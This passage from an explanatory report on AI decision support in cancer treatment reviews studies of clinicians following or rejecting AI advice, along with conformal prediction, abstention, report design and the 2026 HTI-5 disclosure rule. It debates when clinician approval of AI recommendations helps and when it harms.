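| Average rating, labelled highly sensitive | 70 | 68 |
| Average rating, labelled less sensitive | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

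Physicians withheld the drug that worked from 44% of the patients with the less favourable label, although it would have made all of them more likely to recover. These choices made the labels look accurate. An average physician treated 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 19 recover, but treated only 17 of the others and saw about 12 recover. The recovery rate among treated patients was the same in both groups, but 19 successes leave a stronger impression than 12. Counting untreated patients too, these figures imply recovery in about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second. A hospital comparing only those two rates might conclude that the labels were accurate.

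Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians had no other information, not even the disease or the patients' histories. A doctor who knows so little may reasonably defer to the labels, but the outcomes of 60 patients were also evidence, and most physicians made too little use of them. In the experiment with the working drug, physicians who thought the AI reliable, or who liked AI in general, were no more likely than the others to follow the labels.

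Clinicians also follow wrong advice in familiar diseases. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians from nine US states real hospital cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians decided whether to give each patient antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure or steroids for chronic lung disease. On the conditions that the model got wrong, clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time. Those who saw the wrong prediction were right 50% of the time, giving more unnecessary treatments (55% instead of 40%) and missing more necessary ones (41% instead of 31%). Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians, though the study was too small for a firm comparison between the professions.

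Training in AI doesn't seem to remove the problem. NEJM Clinician reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Those who received answers with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose answers had none planted. The trial took place in Pakistan in summer 2025, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

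Pathologists are among those best placed to catch the software's mistakes, since they can examine the same slide. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight French pathologists read 115 throat biopsies twice, with and without an AI diagnosis, at least two weeks apart. They recognised 89% of the invasive cancers with AI and 83% without it. But in five readings, a pathologist who had found the cancer unaided missed it after seeing the software's wrong diagnosis. Less experienced pathologists sometimes accepted the software's diagnosis of normal tissue or a mild abnormality when the biopsy showed cancer, even though the software had marked its confidence as low. The software's errors were real rather than planted, which makes the result more realistic, but there were few of them.

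Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The supposed AI was right about the first ten, which built up trust, and then wrong about 12 of the remaining 40. When its suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. A real hospital would probably soon stop using a tool that was wrong this often.

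### Rejecting good advice

Telling clinicians to ignore the software would prevent all these errors, but it would also deprive them of good advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured, in one experiment, how often people followed wrong advice and how often they rejected correct advice. The participants may not have been clinicians. The advice was right in 75% of decisions. The table shows what participants did per 100 decisions.

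| | Followed the advice | Overrode it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 54.2 | 20.8 | 75 |
| Advice wrong | 15.3 | 9.7 | 25 |

Participants overrode the advice about 30% of the time, and about two-thirds of those overrides were mistakes. They overrode wrong advice somewhat more often than right advice (39% compared with 28%), so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but not enough to improve on the advice. They were right in at most 64% of decisions, and would have been right in 75% if they had always followed the advice. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that a hospital's staff are exercising good judgement.

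Doctors also reject correct advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looked for early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus and gave a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's. They disregarded a correct suggestion and ended with a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases, while a correct suggestion led them to fix a mistake in only 8%. The throat pathologists rejected a correct AI diagnosis of invasive cancer in 15 readings, calling the tissue a severe precancerous change instead, even though the software had reported high confidence in 12 of those readings.

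How much clinicians rely on advice varies with the task and the clinician. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that a group consisting mostly of nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they trusted these less on average than the correct ones. It contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists mostly trusted their own judgement over the AI's. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* explains that the dermatologists were classifying images of skin lesions, which is close to their daily work. An oncologist has no comparable experience for judging a prediction based on 15,000 genes.

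A short calculation shows when advice does more good than harm. Suppose right advice raises clinicians' accuracy by *g* points and wrong advice lowers it by *l* points. If the advice is right in a share *a* of cases, clinicians gain on average when *ag* > (1 − *a*)*l*, which means

*a* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, a 2020 experiment with liver cancers, pathologists working alone diagnosed 76% of the more difficult cases correctly. With the software, they diagnosed 95% correctly when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. Because wrong advice lowered accuracy by 45 points and right advice raised it by only 19, the software has to be right in about 70% of such cases before it helps. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays gained 13.4 points from right feedback and lost 4.8 from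 wrong feedback, so even software that was right only 27% of the time would have helped them slightly.

Both figures are rough, because the cases that software gets wrong may also be harder for people. Still, they suggest that the same model could help one group of clinicians and harm another. The invented drug-response model in the earlier example was correct for 70 of 100 patients. Clinicians who responded to it as the liver pathologists responded to their software would gain almost nothing.

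### Whether explanations help clinicians detect errors

Developers often add an explanation so that clinicians can judge a recommendation before accepting it. However, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, and found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, changes to the interface affected how often participants followed the advice but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad. With one version, they followed 68% of the right advice and overrode 44% of the wrong advice, while with another they followed 77% and overrode 35%.

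In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to people's tendency to accept an answer and the reasons given for it without working through those reasons. That would fit the antidepressant experiment, in which simple explanations accompanied the loss of accuracy.

Explanations may still be useful for other purposes. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians to think aloud while choosing treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Individual pieces of information from the AI helped some of them consider alternatives or resolve contradictions in the case, whether or not they accepted a recommendation.

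People may learn to use explanations if they find out afterwards whether the AI was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. They compared how well people and AI performed together with how well the better of the two performed alone. When people received explanations but never learned the right answer, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. When they received both, it did 0.30 better, although the margin of error included zero. These are comparisons between different studies, and no study in the collection tested feedback by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others.

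Oncologists rarely get feedback of that quality. They wait weeks or months for a scan, and the result reflects the patient's general health and luck as well as the choice of drug. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning. But in the experiment with the invented disease, physicians learned the outcome at once, 60 times in a row, and still believed the false labels. They received no explanation, so the experiment doesn't contradict the reanalysis, but it shows that feedback alone may not be enough.

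An explanation probably helps most when the clinician can check it against something else, such as the pathologist's own grade or the trial behind a recommended chemotherapy. Clinicians can't check a list of influential genes from a model like Maria's in this way.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Another approach is to ask clinicians for their own decision first. Agudo and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with participants who judged whether defendants were guilty. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgement. The X-ray readers described above also answered before seeing the AI feedback, and they lost only 4.8 points when it was wrong. However, students lost 9.6 points, so answering first does not fully protect people who are unsure of themselves.

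Answering before seeing the software's advice takes time, and clinicians may become attached to their first answer. The doctors examining Barrett's oesophagus gave their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and they disregarded good advice more often than they benefited from it. No study mentioned here has compared answering before seeing the advice with answering afterwards among oncologists choosing drugs.

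Some designers go further and withhold the answer, perhaps by offering several options or showing advice only on request, in the hope that people will think more for themselves. This can go wrong. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who do not particularly enjoy thinking hard rarely ask for optional advice, and a large experiment with physicians produced the opposite of what the researchers expected.

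*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiment, in which 228 US critical-care physicians were given complex sepsis cases. For each case, the physician chose one of 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five specialists had rated these combinations beforehand. The advice came from a real model that does well on ordinary patients but poorly on complex ones. Physicians saw a single recommendation, a short list of options to consider, or a list of options to avoid. They also treated one case without advice.

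| Advice | Best treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. When it was poor, they often chose a similar treatment, for example by accepting the advice on fluids but changing the drugs. A few wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. As a group, physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, but their lead over physicians without advice could be due to chance. Some also relied too much on the advice, since the recommended treatment became more popular by a similar amount whether it was good or poor.

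For a tumour board, the sensible compromise may be to write down a provisional choice, then look at one clear recommendation from the software and discuss any difference. The record would also show how often the software changes the board's mind, though not whether those changes are improvements.

### The case against mandatory approval

Some critics conclude that requiring a person to approve every decision can make decisions worse. The best evidence for this comes from Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the arrangements studied.

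For example, in one of the pooled studies, an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right.

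This argument becomes stronger as AI improves. The pooled experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and models have improved a great deal since. If the same pattern holds, clinicians' changes would reduce accuracy on any task where AI has since overtaken them. A patient who would have done better with the unaltered recommendation could reasonably question the purpose of requiring a clinician's approval.

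Ben Green makes a different objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After surveying 41 such policies, Green argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. The policies then do harm by making faulty algorithms seem acceptable. Agencies can adopt a poor tool on the grounds that a person will check it, then blame that person when it fails. Green proposes that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their form of oversight works.

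In the Duke trials, several layers of review made worthless models appear safe. A hospital could repeat the mistake on a smaller scale by having an oncologist click "approve" on dozens of the software's rankings a week. Each approval would look like a medical judgement in the records, even if the oncologist had stopped reading the rankings.

Vaccaro and colleagues compared each human-AI combination with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, but a hospital often doesn't know in advance which that will be. The combinations did considerably better than people working alone, with an effect size of 0.64. So the findings support leaving people out only where someone has already shown that the AI is better for that task and those patients. An average can be misleading here. In records of 6,928 patients, the sepsis model's recommendations did better overall than the doctors' decisions,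 but not in several groups of complex cases.

Better design can also improve how well people and AI perform together. Buçinca and colleagues trained a program to vary the help it gave, for example by withholding a recommendation when the AI was uncertain. In two experiments with 316 and 964 participants, people who received this varied help prescribed exercise more accurately than those who received any fixed kind, and did better than either people or the AI alone. The task was much simpler than choosing a cancer drug, but the result shows that combining people with AI does not have to reduce accuracy.

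Clinician approval also has purposes beyond making predictions more accurate. The experiments generally gave people and AI the same case and asked the same question, but in a hospital the oncologist may know that the biopsy came from the wrong tumour or that the patient would refuse the drug. Catching such problems improves the decision even if the oncologist predicts drug response poorly. This supports giving clinicians specific things to check, but not asking them to second-guess every number.

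Green's objection holds up better against these replies than the general claim that people make AI worse. Green objects only to counting a person's approval as a safeguard before anyone has tested it, which doesn't mean AI should run without human oversight. The claim that people reduce accuracy has little support so far for drug-response models, because the models predict poorly for new patients and nobody has measured whether oncologists do any better.

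### Why drug response is harder to test

In pathology, researchers can compare a diagnosis with the agreed opinion of experts who studied the same slide, but they have no such standard for drug choice because nobody sees how a patient would have done on the other drug. If an oncologist overrides the model's advice and gives docetaxel, nobody can say whether the override was a mistake.

Researchers who want to test how clinicians respond to wrong advice need a way to decide which advice is wrong. Vinas and colleagues invented a disease so that they could set the recovery rates. The antidepressant and sepsis experiments used expert panels, which measure agreement with experts rather than what would have happened to the patient. Panels work less well for a machine-learning drug-response model, because even experts can't predict a drug's effect from the activity of 15,000 genes. If the model's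 advice relied on a real effect that the experts didn't know about, the panel would mark it as wrong.

Hospital records alone do not show whether overriding the software helps patients. Suppose oncologists override a model's choice of drug in 100 patients, give docetaxel instead, and see 12 responses. The overrides helped on balance if the model's drug would have worked in 8 of these patients and did harm if it would have worked in 25, but the records would be identical in both cases. Comparing these patients with others who received the model's drug could mislead, since oncologists may override mostly when a patient is too frail for it. Acceptance rates, such as those for the dosing tool CURATE.AI in a later section, measure only how often clinicians agreed with the software.

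A randomised trial could answer the question for a group of patients. When the board and the model recommended different drugs and both were reasonable, the trial would assign one of the two at random. It would need about 280 such patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between response rates of 12% and 25%. If the recommendations differed for one patient in five, the hospitals would have to assess about 1,400 patients to find 280. The trial would show whether the board's or the model's recommendations worked better on average, but not whether overriding the model was right for Maria.

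## What developers build in: uncertainty, abstention and readable reports

Clinicians often fail to notice wrong advice, so developers try to stop some of it before they see it. The software can reject a poor sample, attach a range to a prediction, or withhold the prediction. It can also produce a report that helps the oncologist check the result. Each measure misses some errors, and nearly all the evidence on these measures comes from stored data, with no clinician involved.

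### Checking the sample and the data

The pathologist has already confirmed that Maria's biopsy holds enough tumour cells, but software can also enforce a fixed minimum share. The share matters because laboratories usually measure gene activity across all the cells in a sample together. Suppose a gene has an activity of 100 in Maria's tumour cells and 10 in the surrounding liver. A sample with 70% tumour cells gives a reading of 73, while one with 20% gives 28, and the model would treat the second reading as if the gene were much less active in the tumour. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* (Yasar, Yagin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share is often below 30% in pancreatic cancer. A minimum share does not catch a mix-up, because another patient's sample may also meet it.

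Missing values are a separate problem, since most models need a number for every measurement. In *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, Yaseen, Hippe and colleagues (2026) replaced missing values, about 5% of the measurements, with the average of the training patients. This is reasonable when few values are missing, but it makes a patient look average on measurements where her true value is unknown. A careful developer limits how many values can be missing and withholds the prediction if a heavily weighted gene is among them.

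Software can also reject implausible entries. *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation* (Qin, Sood and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental tool for ovarian cancer that accepts only stages I to IV, ages 18 to 90 and patients who are up and about for at least half the day. Every recommendation in the tests complied with the rules. But the tool would still accept stage II entered by mistake for stage III.

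The hardest check is for tumours unlike the training data. A program can measure how similar a new tumour is to its nearest match in the training set and refuse to predict if the similarity is below a set limit. It can also compare a hospital's patients as a group with the training patients, but the result is difficult to interpret. Papangelou, Kyriakidis and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, found a statistically significant difference between two sets of lymphoma samples (*p* = 0.017), yet their model's uncertainty estimates were as reliable on the second set as on the first. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a COVID-19 case study, such detectors flagged a difference for every task, whether the uncertainty estimates stayed reliable or failed badly. When a detector flags a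 difference, someone still has to find out whether it matters for the prediction.

### Turning past errors into a range

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a range around each new prediction. The developer keeps some cases out of training, compares the model's prediction for each one with the measured result, and sorts the errors by size.

Suppose there are 99 such cases, and the developer wants ranges that contain the true value 90% of the time. With *n* held-out cases and a permitted error rate *α*, the method picks the error at position

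*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

which here is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest absolute error is 1.2, every new prediction becomes a range of ±1.2.

A new case adds a hundredth error to the 99. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. The new error is at most 1.2 if it falls in one of the first 90 places, so there is a 90% chance that it will be at most 1.2. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the model works, so developers can add the method to almost any model.

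Suppose the model predicts the logarithm of the IC50, and a value below 2 counts as sensitive. If the prediction's uncertainty range includes 2, the report reads "undetermined".

| Prediction | Range | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.7 to 1.7 | Sensitive |
| 1.5 | 0.3 to 2.7 | Undetermined |
| 3.6 | 2.4 to 4.8 | Resistant |

This is a form of abstention, in which a model gives no prediction because the prediction would be too uncertain or the case is unlike its training data. A stricter target leads to more abstentions. If the developer set the target at 95% and the 95th smallest error was 1.6, the first row's range would reach 2.1 and that result would also become undetermined.

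The method also works for yes-or-no predictions. The software gives each possible answer a score of one minus its predicted probability, then keeps every answer that scores no higher than a cut-off set using the held-out cases. Maria's model predicts a 34% chance of response, so "response" scores 0.66 and "no response" scores 0.34. If the cut-off is 0.70, both answers stay and her result is undetermined, but if it is 0.60, only "no response" stays.

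### What the 90% refers to

Coverage is the share of cases in which the range, or the set of answers, contains the truth. An undetermined result includes both possible answers, so it always counts as a success. If coverage is 90% and 40 of 100 patients get an undetermined result, all ten errors fall among the other 60 patients, and only 83% of the definite answers are right. An oncologist could easily misread the 90% as the chance that a definite answer is right.

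The guarantee is also an average over cases. Suppose 20 of 100 patients would respond to a drug. If the method covers 76 of the 80 non-responders and 14 of the 20 responders, it reaches its 90% target but is wrong about 6 of the 20 people the drug would help. Papangelou and colleagues warn that conformal prediction gives no guarantee for an individual patient or a particular subgroup. Developers can protect responders better by setting a separate cut-off for each class, but this requires enough responders. By the formula above, a 95% target requires at least 19 held-out cases in each class.

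### Published uses in drug response

Lenhof, Eckhart and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable anti-cancer drug sensitivity prediction and prioritization*, applied conformal prediction to GDSC cell lines, using a random forest with gene activity as its input. They describe this as the method's first use in the field, although *Improved large-scale prediction of growth inhibition patterns* had already attached conformal ranges to predictions for the NCI-60 cell lines. Papangelou and colleagues tried it on cell lines treated with afatinib, a lung-cancer drug, and on patients who took infliximab for arthritis or Crohn's disease. Yaseen and colleagues used scans and blood tests from 27 patients with metastatic lung cancer to predict response to chemotherapy combined with immunotherapy.

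| Study | Cases | Target | Coverage | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenhof and colleagues | Cell lines, 32 drugs | 90% | About 90% | About 20% |
| Papangelou and colleagues, afatinib | Cell lines | 90% | 92.6% | Ranges only |
| Papangelou and colleagues, infliximab | 16 test patients | 95% | 93.8% | 12.5% |
| Yaseen and colleagues, before treatment | 27 patients | 80% | 77.8% | 11% |
| Yaseen and colleagues, with week-3 data | 27 patients | 80% | 81.5% | 15% |

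Coverage was close to the target each time, as expected in theory when the held-out cases resemble the test cases. But the ranges were often too wide to be useful. For afatinib, every prediction had the same range of ±6.77, so the range for a cell line with a predicted IC50 of 2 started below zero, even though an IC50 cannot be negative. In Lenhof and colleagues' work, the average range spanned about half of all the values in the training data.

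Coverage was also lower than the first-row average for the cell lines that really were sensitive, at only about 73%. Using separate cut-offs for each class raised it to 85%. The table below compares the results with and without separate cut-offs.

| | No abstention | With separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive lines called sensitive | 56% | 48% |
| Sensitive lines called resistant | 44% | 15% |
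| Resistant lines called sensitive | 13% | 9% |
| Resistant lines called resistant | 87% | 60% |

The main gain is that the model far less often predicts that a drug won't work when it would. An oncologist who sees a "sensitive" result can rely on it only slightly more than before. If 20% of cell lines were sensitive to a drug, the share of "sensitive" results that were correct would rise from 52% to 57%.

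Lenhof and colleagues got better results when they ranked drugs for one cell line at a time. To make different drugs comparable, they replaced the IC50 with the share of cells that survive at the highest blood concentration a patient reaches on the recommended dose. When they sorted one cell line's drugs by IC50 instead, six of the top eight worked only at concentrations that patients cannot reach. With abstention, a typical list of recommended drugs was 92% correct, up from 76%, and for three-quarters of the cell lines the list still contained the most effective drug. Some of this accuracy may come from drugs that kill most cell lines, which a model can learn to identify with little information about the tumour.

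The lung-cancer study is the closest to Maria's case, though its patients had not yet had any treatment for advanced disease. Abstention improved accuracy with the week-3 data, when 78% of the definite predictions were right, compared with 70% when the model made a prediction for every patient. With the pre-treatment data, it made accuracy slightly worse (75% against 78%). With 27 patients, one patient changes these figures by about four points. All the patients received immunotherapy with chemotherapy, so the study cannot separate a predictive marker from a prognostic one.

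### When the new patients differ

The 90% figure holds only if new patients resemble the held-out cases. If a hospital's laboratory prepares samples differently and the model's errors double, the report will still print ±1.2, with no sign that the errors have grown.

Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, isolated this effect with drug-like molecules. They kept the model and the test molecules fixed and changed only the held-out molecules. For one chemical property, coverage was 84% against a 90% target when the held-out molecules came from the same chemical families as the training data. It was 90% when they came from new families, as the test molecules did. For a second property, coverage stayed above the target in both cases.

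The drop in coverage can be much larger. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), five models of kidney-disease risk all had coverage below 30% on a second dataset, against a target of 90%. In the COVID-19 case study, coverage ranged from 12% to 100% across tasks. Developers therefore can't tell from a test at one hospital what a model's coverage will be at the next.

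Srivastava and Kassetty found that their model's uncertainty was higher when results varied more among similar training molecules. Once they accounted for that variation, uncertainty had almost no link with novelty. A model may give a narrow range and a confident answer for a kind of tumour that was not in its training data, so software needs a separate check for unfamiliar tumours, even if it already abstains when uncertain.

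Qin and colleagues' tool runs five copies of a model and flags a case for review if the copies disagree too much, which happened in 39.9% of ovarian cancer cases. However, copies that learned from the same records can agree on a wrong answer. They would also miss most of the disagreement in the ovarian tumour study described earlier, because they share one design and one dataset. The tool's reviews were simulated, with another model supplying the answers instead of a clinician.

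### Recalibrating for a new hospital

A hospital can correct some of these errors with data from its own patients. Suppose a model like Maria's gives a group of local patients a 34% chance of response, but only 20% respond. In the formula from the first section, the developer can lower the constant *b* until the two agree:

ln(0.20 / 0.80) − ln(0.34 / 0.66) ≈ −0.72

The same change applies to everyone, so a patient with a 50% estimate now gets 33%. Recalibration keeps the patients in the same order, so it cannot fix a model that ranks them badly. It also changes a locked model, which means someone has to validate the new version.

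The hospital can recalibrate conformal ranges in a similar way, by replacing the developer's held-out cases with its own. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) recommends this for images from a new source. Yasar and colleagues tested it on a model that sorts pancreatic tumours into two subtypes, which appear to respond differently to chemotherapy. The model was trained on one group of 140 patients and reached only about 85% coverage on another 150, against a 95% target. Three more elaborate versions of the method did no better. Adding more held-out cases from the first group raised coverage to 93%, but only by leaving 20% of tumours undetermined, and coverage still fell short at targets of 90% and 80%. Recalibrating on 37 samples from the second group restored coverage at every target tested.

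When Yasar and colleagues instead corrected the gene measurements with a standard adjustment for differences between laboratories, the AUROC of their combined model fell from 0.96 to 0.87. They think the adjustment removed real biological differences along with the technical ones.

Local recalibration would be much harder for drug response than for tumour subtype, because a hospital can work out the subtype from a sample but learns whether a drug works only by giving it and waiting for a scan. With a 95% target and a separate cut-off for responders, the hospital would need at least 19 responders, or about 95 treated patients if one in five responds. Maria's hospital may never have given the model's top-ranked drug to anyone with lung cancer. If it has, its doctors chose who received the drug, and those patients may differ from the ones the model will be used on next.

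### What a list of influential genes can show

Many tools also explain a prediction by listing the features that influenced it most. A popular method called SHAP takes the difference between a patient's prediction and the model's average prediction and divides it among the features. If the average predicted chance of response is 20% and Maria's is 34%, SHAP might assign +9 points to gene A, +8 to gene B and −3 to gene C, which add up to the 14-point difference.

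Such a list is good for finding certain faults. If the biggest contribution came from the machine that scanned the slide, or from a gene that only reflects how much liver tissue is in the sample, the developer would know that the model had learned the wrong thing. An oncologist might also notice a plainly incorrect input.

But the list only shows which genes the model relied on. Gene A may have no effect on the drug and just tend to be active in tumours that respond. If two genes always rise and fall together, the model could have used either, and a retrained version might use the other. İlgen and colleagues point out that different explanation methods can give different results for the same prediction, and that no explanation makes up for weak evidence behind the model.

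Yasar and colleagues tried to reduce such disagreement by combining four methods. Of the 30 top-ranked genes, 17 belonged to a known 50-gene signature. The researchers acknowledge that treating this overlap as biological confirmation would be circular, because they had used the same signature to assign the subtypes the model was learning. The Duke papers also cited familiar genes as support, but the software had not selected those genes. As the previous section described, explanations have not reliably helped people tell good advice from bad.

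### A report that an oncologist can check

A report is more useful if it includes facts the oncologist can check against something outside the model. The invented report below shows what Maria's could include.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Undetermined at a 90% target. Estimated chance of response 34% (docetaxel 12%) |
| Sample | Liver biopsy, 45% tumour cells (minimum 30%) |
| Data used | Activity of 14,870 of 15,000 genes. No mutations, scans or medical history |
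| Validated on | 410 patients, 61 with lung cancer, 9 of them previously treated with immunotherapy |
| Evidence grade | None for this prediction |
| Contrary evidence | No trial of this drug in lung cancer. Two of the 9 most similar patients responded |
| Model version | 2.3, locked in January 2026, not recalibrated for this hospital |

The word "undetermined" comes first because a reader who sees 34% in large type may stop before reaching the caveat. The validation entry is probably the most informative, because it shows the oncologist that the model has hardly been tested on people like Maria. Two responses among nine patients is compatible with a true response rate from about 3% to 60%. The report should also give the model's accuracy for the drug in question because, as Sada Del Real and colleagues stress, a model with a good overall score can still fail on individual drugs. The version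 number lets the hospital find every affected patient if the developer later discovers a fault.

Besides ESMO's ESCAT scale, many laboratories grade evidence using the levels in OncoKB, a database run by Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The two scales correspond roughly as follows.

| Evidence that the mutation predicts benefit | ESCAT | OncoKB |
|---|---|---|
| Established in this cancer | I | 1 (recognised by the FDA) or 2 (in expert guidelines) |
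| Promising clinical results in this cancer | II | 3A |
| Clinical benefit in another cancer | III | 3B |
| Laboratory evidence | IV | 4 |

ESCAT also has tier V, for treatments that shrink tumours without a meaningful benefit to patients, and tier X, for mutations with no evidence. OncoKB has levels R1 and R2 for mutations that make a tumour resistant, and a report should list these under contrary evidence. İlgen and colleagues note that databases can classify the same mutation differently, so a report should name the database and the date of the search.

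Both scales grade the link between a named alteration and a drug. A prediction from the activity of 15,000 genes has no such link, so the report should list its grade as "none". If Maria's tumour also had a mutation with a tier III match, the report should print that grade beside the mutation. Printing it beside the model's 34% would wrongly suggest that the grade supports the prediction.

Existing prototypes cover only part of this. Qin and colleagues' tool produces a report with the patient's profile, a recommendation and its confidence, a comparison of treatments, the reasons for the choice and a simulated course of the disease. The report's listed contents do not include a validation population, an evidence grade or a model version. Yaseen and colleagues' screen shows the probability and the answers that remain possible. If both answers remain, it displays advice to monitor more closely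 or order more tests, and not to change treatment because of that result. Neither team has tested its report with clinicians at work.

### Disclosure rules for health-record software

US hospitals are about to lose a federal rule that gives them much of this information. The rule covers federally certified electronic health-record software, which hospitals need for some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, this software has had to give users 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool it offers, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains. These include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, its validation results and how the developer will monitor it. Developers must also manage the tool's risks.

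In October 2026 the government finalised the HTI-5 rule, which drops the disclosure requirement. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, describes this as the end of AI "model cards" for decision support. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the final rule is milder overall than the version proposed in December 2025. According to its text, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after publication, with some parts following on 1 January 2027. The old duty therefore still formally applies in early December, but only for a few weeks.

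ONC, the federal office for health IT, argues that the rule reduces the burden on developers and health providers and supports innovation. The list of 31 items was at least as useful to the hospital staff who choose software as to busy doctors, for whom it is long, although disclosure alone never made a tool accurate. Those staff will now depend on what a vendor agrees to tell them. A hospital can still demand the same 31 items in its contract, but a small one may lack the bargaining power to get them.

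FDA device-labelling rules do not depend on health-record certification, so they still apply to a company that sells a model like Maria's. A company that claims its software is non-device decision support must still let clinicians review the basis of the software's recommendations. The gap is widest for a model that a hospital laboratory writes for itself, because neither requirement clearly covers it.

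### Too many warnings

Each check produces false alarms, and they add up. Suppose a report runs six checks, and each wrongly warns about 10% of sound cases. If the checks are independent, the share of sound cases with at least one warning is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

Real checks overlap, so the true share would be lower. Even so, a tumour board with 10 to 20 minutes per patient will soon stop reading warnings that appear on a third of its reports and rarely turn out to matter.

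Developers can reduce the number of undetermined cases by accepting more errors. After recalibration, Yasar and colleagues' subtype model reached 98% coverage with a 95% target, but it left 61% of tumours undetermined. With an 80% target, coverage was 89% and only 7% were undetermined. They favour a target of 80% or 90%, with an expert reviewing the undetermined cases. Expert review is sensible for subtypes because a pathologist can examine the tumour in other ways, but there may be no expert who can predict drug response better than the model.

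*MedBayes-Lite* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off for language models that answer medical exam questions. A model moved to a different exam gave confident wrong answers to about 21% of the questions with serious consequences. Recalibration and abstention together cut this to almost zero, but the model answered fewer questions. Models that were already well calibrated did not benefit.

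It would help if developers separated faults that should stop a report from doubts that the report should state. A sample with too few tumour cells should produce no prediction, because a number still influences people even with a warning beside it. The report can mention a small validation group in an ordinary line. The developer can then count how often each warning leads someone to find a real problem, and remove warnings that almost never do.

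A model may also abstain more often for some groups of patients than for others. If few patients with a rare cancer or from a minority group contributed to the training data, a well-designed model will more often decline to predict for them. This is safer than a confident guess, but it gives the least help to patients for whom doctors may also have the least evidence. The overall abstention rate doesn't show this difference, so hospitals should ask developers for the rate in each group.

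## Checks in the clinic: tumour boards, limits and recorded overrides

The hospital decides how far its staff may act on a software report. It can restrict what the software may recommend, ask specialists to review the recommendations, and record what they did and why. Oncologists have prescribed doses recommended by CURATE.AI, a system developed at the National University of Singapore. It recommends how much of a drug to give, not which drug, using only the patient's own data.

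### The curve and the permitted range

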